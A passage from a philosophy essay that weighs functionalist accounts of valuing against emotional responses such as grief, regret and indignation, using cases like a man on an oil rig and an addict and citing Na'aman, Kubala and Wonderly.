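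Emotions after a choice can be particularly informative about what someone values. The man on the oil rig may miss his wife badly and still think he was right to go. A colleague who took the same job and never thought of his own wife would have made the same trade-off, but we would doubt that he valued her company as much. Na'aman (2015) argues in *Loving, Valuing, Regretting, and Being Oneself* that regret over what happens to the people and things we care about reflects how far our attachments make us who we are.

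### What a broader functional account gives up

A functionalist can accept most of this. Indignation, grief and regret have typical causes and effects, so they can be part of the role that makes a state count as valuing. For example, an offer of money to give up a friend causes indignation, and losing the friend causes grief.

Including emotions in an account of valuing creates a problem for anyone who hoped to identify valuing with weights. Suppose two people would make the same sacrifices for a friend, but one of them would feel no loss if an equally entertaining companion took the friend's place. Kubala treats this lack of loss as a sign that someone values a thing only for what it provides. A functionalist who counts emotions as part of valuing can distinguish these two people, but not by their sacrifices alone.

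The functionalist also can no longer use a single number to measure how much someone values something. Someone might spend more on her dog than on her oldest friend but grieve longer for the friend. There is no obvious rate for converting months of grief into dollars, so her weights don't show which she values more overall.

The broader account no longer implies that a route-planning program values quiet, because nothing in the program does what annoyance or regret does in a person. But functionalists must then say whether a state with all the effects of grief would count if nobody felt it. If they say yes, they still disagree with anyone who thinks valuing requires real feeling. If they say no, they have given up the idea that only a state's role matters.

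Even real feelings don't always separate valuing from craving. In *Attachment, Addiction, and Vices of Valuing*, Wonderly points out that addicts and people attached to someone they love often report the same persistent thoughts, intense longing, bliss when they have the drug or the person, and dejection when they go without for too long. A functionalist who defined valuing by choices and these feelings together would have to say that the unwilling addict values his drug. To avoid this, the account also has to cover how people respond to their own feelings, as Lewis and Scheffler do in different ways. The addict would gladly take a pill that ended his longing for good, but the man on the oil rig probably wouldn't want to stop missing his wife.
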